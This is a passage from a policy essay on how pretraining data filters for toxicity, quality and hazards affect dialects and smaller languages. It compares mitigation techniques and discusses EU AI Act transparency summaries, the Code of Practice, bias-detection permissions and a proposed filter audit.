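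The developer also needs enough labelled examples. *Where Does the Asymmetry Enter?* (2026) audited a content moderation system using only 12 safe items in one language group. The system wrongly flagged two of them, compared with four of 46 in English. The gap was 8 percentage points, but the test had only about an 11% chance of detecting such a difference. In the worked case, estimating the 3% error rate to within one percentage point would take about 1,100 harmless texts. Estimating the 60% catch rate to within five points would take about 370 harmful texts. To find that many in a random sample, people who know the dialect would have to read about 7,400 texts. A large developer could easily afford this for one dialect, but perhaps not for fifty.

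Developers can sometimes correct a classifier's errors on a specific kind of language by adding labelled examples of it to the training data. In *Same Sentence, Different Construct* (2026), the language model GLM wrongly flagged 10.4% of non-hateful statements about Black people and at most 3.6% of those about other groups. Eight of the 13 false alarms about Black people were reclaimed slurs. Adding labelled examples of such uses could address these errors without requiring a dialect detector or loosening the filter for other content.

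### Thresholds for whole languages

Separate thresholds are easier to apply to languages than to dialects, because software can identify languages far more reliably. *Apertus* (2025) describes an open model of 70 billion parameters, trained on 15 trillion tokens, whose developers built a toxicity classifier for each of nine languages. They removed the highest-scoring 5% of web documents in each language. They left the web text of smaller languages largely as it was, because there was so little of it.

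This removes the same share of documents from each language, but the error rate varies with how many of them are toxic. If 1% of a language's documents are toxic, at least four fifths of what the filter removes is harmless. If 10% are toxic, the filter misses at least half of them.

Rules about length and repetition can also vary by language. *FineWeb2* (2025) compared the thresholds designed for English with several ways of calculating new ones from each language's web pages or Wikipedia. It ruled out any combination in which a single filter would have removed more than 75% of the data in any tested language. This safeguard is crude, but a provider could easily apply it to any group it can identify.

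### Rewriting harmful text

Rewriting keeps the information in a harmful document but changes its presentation. *Safety Pretraining* sets out a full procedure:

1. Two classifiers score each document from 0 (safe) to 5, and the higher score counts.
2. A Llama model with 8 billion parameters rewrites documents that score 1 to 3 so that they explain the risks, in formats such as podcasts and classroom lectures.
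3. The most harmful documents, with scores of 4 or 5, become dialogues in which an assistant refuses a request and gives its reasons.
4. The Llama model turns those dialogues into educational articles about why the behaviour is wrong.

The team pretrained 1.7-billion-parameter models on successive versions of the data and gave them safety training. It then finetuned them on school mathematics, because even harmless finetuning can weaken refusals. The table shows how often harmful requests succeeded afterwards. Each row from the third onwards adds one ingredient to the row above.

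| Pretraining data | Harmful requests that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 38.8% |
| Documents scoring 0 only | 43.8% |
| Rewritten documents added | 33.6% |
| Refusals added | 25.1% |
| Educational articles added | 20.0% |
| Tags added | about 8% |

Deleting the harmful text and doing nothing else gave the worst result. The versions the team compared averaged between 42.7% and 43.5% on nine general benchmarks, so the rewriting did not noticeably reduce ability.

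Timing also matters. Sam and colleagues usually got their safest models under ordinary text generation when they started adding this material after 20% to 60% of pretraining. However, models that started later also received less of it, so timing was not the only difference between them.

The method takes a lot of computation relative to training a small model. Generating a token takes roughly two operations per parameter, and training on one takes six. So generating the project's 100 billion synthetic tokens took about a quarter as much computation as training a 1.7-billion-parameter model on 600 billion tokens. Rewriting the same share of the corpus for a model the size of Apertus would add only about 0.6% to the training computation, because the rewriting model can stay small.

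Rewriting helps with completeness because it keeps the subject in the corpus, but it can remove details. One of the project's examples is a web page about a postcard of the 1920 lynchings in Duluth, Minnesota. The rewrite begins as a conversation between a parent and child about "a postcard from a long time ago", and the published extract omits the city and the year.

Rewriting flagged texts instead of deleting them may not make the corpus any more representative. If a classifier wrongly flags 30% of a dialect's harmless texts and a Llama model turns them into standard English, the corpus loses those examples of the dialect, as it would if the developer had deleted them. Rewriting for quality carries the same risk. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) describes how developers use language models to rephrase noisy web pages in the style of sources such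 as Wikipedia.

### Tagging and masking

Tagging keeps harmful text in the training data and marks it. *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* (2023) describes an early version, which puts one marker before each sentence or line that scores well and another before each one that scores badly. After training, the developer gives the model the good marker before it generates text.

*Safety Pretraining* uses a single marker, inserted at random at 5% of the positions in unsafe passages. When the finished model writes, a search procedure estimates how likely the marker is to come next after each of several possible continuations, then discards the half where it is most likely. This produced the drop to about 8% in the table. When the team introduced the marker only during finetuning, about 30% of harmful requests still succeeded, so a developer cannot get the same result by adding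 the marker at the end.

The search needs extra computation for every answer. Sam and colleagues also found that starting the tags earlier slightly increased refusals of harmless requests. Tagging is a poor substitute for a hazard filter on an open-weight model, because the model would still contain the dangerous knowledge and anyone who downloads it can switch the search off.

A developer can avoid biased toxicity scores by labelling training text with its source instead. In *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025), models trained with such labels produced less toxic text when the prompt began with Wikipedia's web address. Prompting this way presumably also makes the output sound more like Wikipedia.

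Masking goes further than tagging by changing what the model learns from a passage. In *Teaching Models to Understand (but not Generate) High-risk Data*, Wang, Finlayson and colleagues (2025) kept harmful sentences in the model's context but did not train it to predict them, much as the milder version of Rathi and Radford's filter treats medical tokens. The model learns from an insult only how to predict the harmless text that follows it.

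Wang and colleagues took a 1-billion-parameter Olmo model near the end of its pretraining and trained it on another 4 billion tokens, about 5% of them from Reddit documents that had failed a toxicity filter. Probes on its activations recognised toxic comments better than probes on a model trained without these documents. They also did better than probes on a model that had learned to predict the toxic sentences in the usual way, and that model wrote significantly more toxic text. Harmless Reddit sentences alone did not improve recognition, so the benefit seems to come from the toxic sentences.

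Another version of the method penalised the model for predicting the most toxic sentences. It made the model worse than masking did at predicting harmless Reddit text, with a perplexity of 17.9 against 17.1. A dialect that the classifier often flags by mistake would probably suffer too, so masking looks safer. The model can still learn something about reading a dialect from text masked by mistake, though not about writing it. Losing some ability to write the dialect may be acceptable, since Deas and colleagues cite research in which African American users preferred chatbots that replied in standard English.

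Both tagging and masking help most with completeness for systems that have to recognise abuse.

### Putting text back

Collecting new text is the only way to add speakers and subjects that the corpus lacks, but it is slow. For African American English, Deas and colleagues used a collection of recorded conversations that contained only 11,787 short passages. They warn that gathering more without the community's consent could create privacy risks. Ungless, Vitsakis and colleagues (2024), in *ETHICS WHITEPAPER*, advise researchers to involve affected communities from the start instead of asking for feedback later, and note that projects often fail to pay them fairly.

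Repeating existing text (upsampling) takes far fewer resources. In *TildeOpen LLM*, Bergmanis, Kronis and colleagues (2026) used it to train a 30-billion-parameter model covering 34 European languages. They repeated text in the smaller languages up to about 2.5 times, which raised Latvian from 9.8 billion tokens to 22.9 billion. English still had 397 billion, so they also varied the mix of languages during training. They spread the first 150 billion tokens and the last 500 billion evenly across languages, and used a more natural distribution for the 1.35 trillion in between.

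The model produced good text in smaller languages. Professional editors found fewer than one error per 100 words in its Latvian, against three for EuroLLM and almost ten for Google's Gemma 2. However, it scored 59.9% on translated MMLU questions, which test knowledge, against Gemma 2's 69.3%. The three models also differ in size, total data and how they split words into tokens, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the repetition or the new order.

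The project also shows that improving one kind of balance can easily worsen another. To exclude propaganda, Bergmanis and colleagues removed groups of Russian documents whose keywords concerned geopolitics, history, war or LGBT subjects. This took out about 5% of the Russian text, presumably including some harmless writing about gay and transgender people.

Repeating the documents that survive filtering cannot fully replace the variety lost with the deleted ones. In the earlier example of a dialect whose share of the corpus fell from 2% to 1.24%, repeating the surviving documents about 1.6 times would restore the 2%. A regulator who looked only at shares would see no problem, but the corpus would still lack the 8,400 deleted documents and any words, opinions and subjects found only in them.

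Repeating filtered text also amplifies any distortion the filter introduced. Deas and colleagues found that C4's word list changed the mix of grammatical features in the dataset's African American English. Omitting a form of "to be", as in "he running", was the most common feature before filtering and far less common afterwards. Repeating the filtered text would preserve that skew, so a developer should correct the filter first.

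Repeating data too many times can also make a model memorise it. Bergmanis and colleagues cite earlier research suggesting that the risk begins at three to four repetitions. In their own tests, the model partly reproduced an Estonian medical text that had appeared several times in the corpus. Repetition can therefore add only a limited amount of data for the smallest languages. Irish had only about 0.3 billion tokens before repetition and 0.6 billion after.

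### A fuller model beside the filtered one

A developer can also keep two models, a filtered one for the public and a fuller one for vetted researchers or for detecting abuse. A tool for classifying emergency calls could then use the fuller model while a general chatbot used the filtered one. For biosecurity and virology, where the same text is both dangerous and useful, this may be the only technique that meets the completeness criterion.

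Training both the filtered model and a detector from scratch would roughly double the computation, and TildeOpen's single run took about 1.5 million GPU-hours. Copying the filtered model and continuing to train the copy on the removed text takes much less. Wang and colleagues improved their small model's recognition of toxicity with at most four GPUs for 36 hours per run. They used 4 billion tokens, which would be 0.2% of TildeOpen's total. A detector whose output is never shown to the public does not need masking, though masking gave better recognition in their tests.

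The other drawbacks may be larger. The developer has to store the removed text securely, vet users, and test and document two models. A leaked copy of the fuller model would undo the filter for everyone. Vetting could also exclude small firms that build legitimate products. Some material, such as illegal images of children, cannot go into either model.

This approach does little for a missing dialect, because nobody should have to apply for special access to a model that understands them.

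### How the techniques compare

| Technique | Criterion it helps most | Main cost or weakness | Largest model in the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold for each dialect | Representativeness | Unreliable detection, labelled texts | None pretrained |
| Threshold for each language | Representativeness | A classifier for each language | 70 billion parameters |
| Rewriting | Completeness | Can erase dialect and detail | 1.7 billion |
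| Tagging | Completeness | Knowledge stays, slower generation | 1.7 billion |
| Masking | Completeness for detection | Labels for each sentence | 1 billion, late training only |
| Upsampling and reordering | Representativeness | Little new variety, memorisation | 30 billion |
| Fuller second model | Completeness for special purposes | Security, vetting, double testing | 1 billion, detection only |

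The published experiments on rewriting, tagging and masking used models far below frontier scale, though frontier developers may already use some of these methods privately. The research on dialect thresholds tested classifiers but did not pretrain a language model on the text that a looser threshold would keep. Larger models have been trained with separate thresholds and upsampling for whole languages, but neither Apertus nor TildeOpen was released with an otherwise identical model trained without these methods.

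Rewriting could have a larger or smaller advantage over deletion at frontier scale. It takes a smaller share of total compute as the trained model grows, but deletion may also do less damage to larger models, which would reduce the advantage.

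## How the trade-off could be governed

Techniques such as separate thresholds help only if someone measures what a filter removes and has a reason to act on the result. Model makers control the filters but publish little that outsiders could use to measure what is removed.

### The public summary of training data

Article 53(1)(d) of the AI Act requires every provider of a general-purpose model to publish a summary of the content used to train the model. Open-source developers, who are exempt from some other documentation duties, must publish one too. The summary must follow the template in the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025).

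The template's first two sections cover the model, the general character of its data, and the sources of that data. The third, "data processing aspects", requires the provider to describe only how it respects copyright holders who have opted out of data mining and how it removes content that is illegal under EU law, such as child abuse images and terrorist material. The instructions exclude "data selection practices, for example to increase the capability of the model", so quality filters fall outside the section. A toxicity filter falls within it only to the extent that the text it removes is illegal, and most insults are legal. Most virology papers are also legal, so a filter that removes hazardous material need not appear either. An optional field allows the provider to describe its other filters.

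The rest of the template reveals little about filtering. Providers give the size of their data after preprocessing, and only as one of three ranges, the highest being more than 10 trillion tokens. Two developers that each kept 15 trillion tokens would report the same range, even if one had collected 60 trillion and the other 16 trillion. Providers have to describe the languages in the data, but its regional or demographic characteristics only where that information is relevant, readily available and practicable to give.

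An earlier draft, presented in the European AI Office's January 2025 slides, *Template for summary of training data*, included a broader field on "unwanted content". Providers would have described what they considered unwanted and listed the blocklists, keywords and classifiers they used against it. This would have covered toxicity and hazard filters, and probably some quality filters. By July, the Commission had narrowed the field to illegal content. Its notice does not specifically explain the change, but describes the template as protecting trade secrets, including "the precise manner in which providers curate the data".

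One of the template's stated aims is to help companies that build on a model assess the diversity of its data and guard against discrimination. The narrower field serves this aim poorly because companies cannot assess diversity well from a list of languages.

### Five early summaries

*Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) presents a method for grading these documents. The method divides the template into 242 checks, such as whether the provider's contact details are present, and gives more weight to the more important ones. Some checks measure transparency, meaning whether the information is clear, complete, consistent and correct. Others measure usefulness, meaning whether people can find and understand it. One evaluator scored each summary and a second verified the scores.

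By 20 January 2026, researchers had found only four of the legally required summaries, none from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Mistral, OpenAI or xAI. They also graded a similar document for Microsoft's Phi-4, which Microsoft had not labelled as one of these summaries.

| Model | Developer | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus | Swiss AI Initiative | 92.9% | 97.1% |
| Bielik v3 | SpeakLeash | 88.0% | 71.1% |
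| Bria 3.2 | Bria AI | 87.0% | 94.7% |
| SmolLM3 | Hugging Face | 82.5% | 86.0% |
| Phi-4 | Microsoft | 33.3% | 24.5% |

The results show that fairly small organisations can complete the template well, so the form is a poor excuse for the large developers' silence. The smaller differences in the table deserve less weight because Bielik's total for usefulness doesn't match the scoring method described. The paper describes each total as the average of the section scores, which would give Bielik about 83%, not 71%.

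Readers also learn little about filtering from a high score, because the method measures how well a developer completed the template. Apertus scored 100% on data processing, but a developer can get that score without reporting how much text it removed from any group.

### What large developers have published since August

The AI Office has been able to enforce the rules for general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Commission can evaluate models, restrict access to them, and fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million. For a missing or inadequate summary, the limit is the higher of those two amounts. Models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

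The prospect of fines seems to have had some effect. In December 2025, Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* (2025) found only very brief descriptions of training data from OpenAI and Google. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.5* (2026) is dated 29 July, four days before enforcement began. On 7 August, *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) gave the first count under the new powers. It came from AI Accountability Lab, the group at Trinity College Dublin where Blankvoort and Pandit work. The lab's running tracker, *GPAI Training Transparency*, has since reached 80 summaries and lists 46 models that seem to need one but lack it.

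The lab gave the large developers mediocre grades. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra received a C+ for transparency and a D+ for usefulness. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and Meta's Muse Spark each received a C and a D+, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro received a C+ and a C. Several small open projects received an A for both.

The summaries describe filtering only briefly. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes the company's text as "curated and filtered for quality and safety" but defines neither "quality" nor "safety". Its measures against illegal content "may include" keyword rules, hash-matching and classifiers, so readers cannot be sure which ones OpenAI used. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026), for Claude Opus 5, covers the removal of illegal content in one sentence, which mentions "active filtering, scoring, moderation, and blocking". Anthropic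 marked the optional field on other processing "Not applicable", so readers cannot tell whether it used a hazard filter like the one it tested in 2025. Neither summary includes a threshold or the amount of text removed, but the template does not require them.

The Swiss National AI Institute's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026) is more informative. It covers Apertus 1.5, identifies the kind of toxicity classifier the institute used and the public data it trained the classifier on, and links to code. Although the model's data covers more than 1,000 languages, the summary doesn't include a removal rate for any of them. Outsiders could calculate some of these rates, because the institute publishes its data and is releasing its processing code. Publishing data and code this fully could partly replace reporting, but few commercial developers would agree to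 it.

Blankvoort and colleagues recommend that the AI Office add more structured questions to the template, explain what each field should contain, and host all the summaries on one website. These changes would make the summaries easier to find and compare. To make them informative about filters, the Commission would also have to change what they cover. It could start by restoring the draft's field on unwanted content. It could also require a removal rate for each official EU language, which neither the draft nor Blankvoort and colleagues propose. This would take little work because software can identify languages reliably, and the rates would reveal almost nothing about how a classifier works.

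### What signatories report in confidence

The AI Office receives more information about safety mitigations than the public does. Under the Code of Practice, a signatory whose model carries systemic risk must give the office a safety report when it puts the model on the market. Measure 7.3 requires this report to describe every safety mitigation, how each one meets the robustness standard in Measure 5.1, and its limitations. A developer that relies on a hazard filter should therefore report, for instance, that further training can restore the knowledge that the filter kept out.

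It is less clear whether "limitations" covers a filter's effects on groups. The term could mean only a failure to reduce the risk, but the Code's own example is a side effect, where training on examples of bad behaviour may make future instances harder to identify. By analogy, a developer whose filter weakened the model's ability to recognise harm should report that too. The loss of a dialect is more doubtful because, unlike the Code's example, it does not normally make a model more dangerous.

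The Code also requires signatories to consider risks to fundamental rights, including non-discrimination, and lists discriminatory bias among the possible sources of systemic risk. A developer that concluded uneven filtering had created such a risk would have to include it in the report. But a systemic risk must be specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models and have a significant impact on the EU market, so slightly lower accuracy for one dialect probably would not qualify. Measure 7.3 is even less likely to cover quality filters, because a developer that uses one to raise test scores is not using it as a safety mitigation.

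Measure 7.3 could therefore cover the group effects of a hazard filter, and perhaps of a toxicity filter, but a signatory that left them out of its report would have a good defence. The AI Office could reduce the uncertainty without new legislation. According to the European Commission, the Office chairs a taskforce of signatories meant to make companies apply the Code consistently, and it could use that taskforce to agree on a broader reading. Even then, the public would see at most a shortened version of the report.

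### Permission to look for bias

A developer may need to know writers' ethnicity to check whether a filter removes more writing by one ethnic group than by others. EU law normally prohibits processing personal data that reveals ethnic origin, religion, health or sexual orientation. Dialect is not on that list, but labelling an identifiable person's posts as African American English could reveal the person's ethnic origin.

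*Article 4a*, which the Digital Omnibus added to the AI Act, allows providers of high-risk systems to process such data when this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. They have to meet six conditions in addition to ordinary data protection law:

- Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be effective.
- The provider limits re-use of the data and protects it with up-to-date security and privacy measures, including pseudonymisation, which replaces names with codes.
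- Only authorised people have access, under strict and documented controls.
- No other party receives the data or has access to it.
- The provider deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period has ended, whichever comes first.
- The provider records why it needed the data and why other data would not do.

The second paragraph extends this permission to other AI systems and to models, on the same conditions. The suspected bias must be likely to affect health and safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to unlawful discrimination. A general-purpose model maker can therefore use sensitive data to check its filter, but the paragraph "does not create any obligation to conduct such bias detection and correction". Article 10 requires the firm that sells a CV scorer to look for bias, but that firm cannot see the filter, and the model maker who can see it is not required to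 look.

The conditions also make a filter audit harder. If text without names is enough, the developer has to use it, but free text is hard to anonymise because a search engine can often find the original post. The ban on access by other parties may exclude an outside auditor, and the deletion rule could prevent a developer from testing its next filter on the same sample.

In *The AI Omnibus* (2026), EDRi, a European network of digital rights groups, opposes the new permission together with Amnesty International and AlgorithmWatch. The groups fear that it will make sensitive data a normal part of AI development. They also doubt that pseudonymisation is enough, because recent AI tools can re-identify people. They are particularly worried about extending the permission beyond high-risk systems, because other systems are exempt from most of the Act's requirements and a regulator might never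 notice misuse.

The EU's data protection authorities took a milder position in a joint opinion on the original proposal in January 2026. They accepted the aim but wanted legislators to keep the strict necessity test and limit the wider permission to serious cases. The final text uses the words "strictly necessary" and restricts the kinds of bias that count.

A defender of Article 4a can reply that a ban also harms people, because if nobody may record who wrote a text, nobody can discover that a filter discards one minority's writing, and its members are harmed without knowing it. The defender can add that the six conditions rule out casual use of the data. This reply is convincing for a small sample of writing from people who have agreed to take part, though their explicit consent may make Article 4a unnecessary. It is much weaker for a developer that wants to guess the ethnicity of millions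 of people from their posts. EDRi's point about oversight also still stands, because the conditions protect people only if somebody checks that developers follow them.

### A filter audit

The AI Act does not prescribe a way to audit a pretraining filter. The procedure below is a suggestion, which combines methods from the research on filtering with ordinary statistics:

1. The auditor chooses the groups and subjects before seeing any results, based on the model's likely uses. For a model that employers will use, these might be the main dialects of each language.
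2. The auditor collects texts as they were before filtering. Three people who know the dialect or subject label each text as harmful or harmless, and the auditor records their disagreements.
3. The auditor runs the developer's filters on the texts at several thresholds and calculates each group's removal rate, with a margin of error.
4. The auditor counts the wrongful removals, meaning the harmless texts that the filters discarded, and compares the groups.
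5. To measure the safety gain, the developer trains small models with and without the filter and compares their toxic output or dangerous knowledge. It should also test harm recognition.
6. The developer records the threshold it chose, the alternatives it rejected and its reasons.

Choosing the groups in advance matters because chance can produce false alarms. If an auditor tests 20 groups that a filter treats equally, each at the usual 95% confidence level, at least one will appear disadvantaged about 64% of the time.

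The audit should also cover all of a developer's filters together. Suppose a toxicity classifier and a quality classifier each wrongly remove 20% of a dialect's harmless texts, independently. Together they remove 36%, so an audit of one classifier would miss nearly half of the loss.

In a hypothetical example, an auditor collects 1,000 harmless texts in a dialect, 1,000 harmless texts in the standard language and 400 harmful texts. The margin of error for a removal rate r in a sample of n texts is about 1.96 × √(r(1 − r) ÷ n).

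| | Threshold 0.5 | Threshold 0.7 | Threshold 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless dialect texts removed | 12% ± 2.0 | 5% ± 1.4 | 2% ± 0.9 |
| Harmless standard texts removed | 4% ± 1.2 | 2% ± 0.9 | 1% ± 0.6 |
| Harmful texts removed | 90% ± 2.9 | 84% ± 3.6 | 60% ± 4.8 |
| Reduction in a small model's toxic output | 30% | 27% | 12% |

Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.7 keeps seven more of every 100 harmless dialect texts but lets through six more of every 100 harmful texts. Raising it again to 0.9 keeps only three more harmless dialect texts per 100 and lets through another 24 harmful texts per 100. A developer could reasonably choose 0.7 for a toxicity filter and give these figures as its reason, but the same figures might justify 0.5 for a hazard filter, where missed documents matter more.

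At a threshold of 0.7, the filter still removes harmless dialect texts more often than standard ones, by three percentage points. The margin of error is about 1.6 points, so the gap is unlikely to be due to chance. The developer should therefore also record what it will do about the gap, such as setting a separate threshold.

The labelling would be manageable. If three people each labelled all 2,400 texts at one a minute, it would take 120 hours in total. Finding the dialect texts could take much longer, and if volunteers supply them, the sample may differ from what a web crawl collects. Using small models is another weakness, because a filter's effects may change with scale.

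### Who should choose the threshold

Developers now choose the filtering thresholds. This has advantages, because they know their own data, can compare thresholds quickly, and lose customers if the model performs badly. However, they do not bear most of the harm when a dialect disappears from the corpus, and they have a commercial reason to favour filters that raise test scores. Recording a reason for each threshold will not restrain them much if nobody outside the company can read the record.

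A standards body could define how to measure wrongful removals, so that different companies' audits can be compared. It should not set the score threshold for removing data, because a score of 0.7 from one classifier does not mean the same as 0.7 from another, and a new classifier would soon make the number obsolete. The draft data standard, prEN 18284, could include a method for measuring wrongful removals, but it is meant for high-risk systems and would not bind model makers.

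The AI Office can demand information from model providers, and it sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Because it can obtain information from many developers, it could notice if all their filters remove the same kind of writing, which no single developer would see. But the Act does not require a general-purpose model's data to be representative, so the office would have little to enforce. It would also be politically risky to let an authority decide which lawful texts developers must remove. The authority would have great influence over what models learn, and China's standard shows that such a power can extend to criticism of the government. A regulator could more safely require an audit and challenge poor reasons without choosing the threshold.

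Outside auditors could examine confidential data without publishing it. The Code already provides for independent evaluators to test some models for systemic risk, and it forbids signatories from retaliating against them for their findings. Extending these provisions to filters would be a fairly small step. But an auditor who wants to be hired again may be reluctant to criticise the company that pays. Researchers who take no money from developers avoid that problem but usually lack access. The AI Accountability Lab, for example, can grade a developer's summary but cannot test its filter.

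The people whose language a filter removes have the strongest claim to be heard. They are also often the best judges of whether a text is abusive, for example when it contains a reclaimed slur. But no organisation represents every speaker of a dialect, and speakers may disagree. Some may not want developers to train on their conversations at all. Speakers should be paid fairly to help choose and label the texts in an audit. A veto over the filter's threshold would be harder to justify, because the abuse that a looser filter lets through can harm other groups.

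No single body is well placed to do all of this. The most workable division is probably for the developer to propose a threshold, speakers of the dialect to label the sample, an outside auditor to check the results against a standard method, and the AI Office to have the power to reject a badly reasoned choice. Under current rules, most of this would be voluntary for developers.

Hazard filters need different treatment because publishing their details could be dangerous. An attacker might use a list of blocked terms to find the most useful papers, and knowing the threshold would help people write text that passes the filter. The Code allows signatories to leave such details out of their public reports. But complete secrecy would prevent doctors and virologists from learning that a model lacks research they need.

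A developer could instead publish the share of harmless papers that its filter removes in each field, and show the term list only to the AI Office and vetted auditors. If the share were 15% for virology and 0.2% for cardiology, a hospital would know to test its virology tools more carefully, while an attacker would learn very little.

There is less reason to keep toxicity and quality filters secret. Spammers could exploit a published quality classifier, since Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz found that reformatting a page can be enough to change the classifier's result. That is a reason to keep the classifier private, but not to withhold the removal rates.
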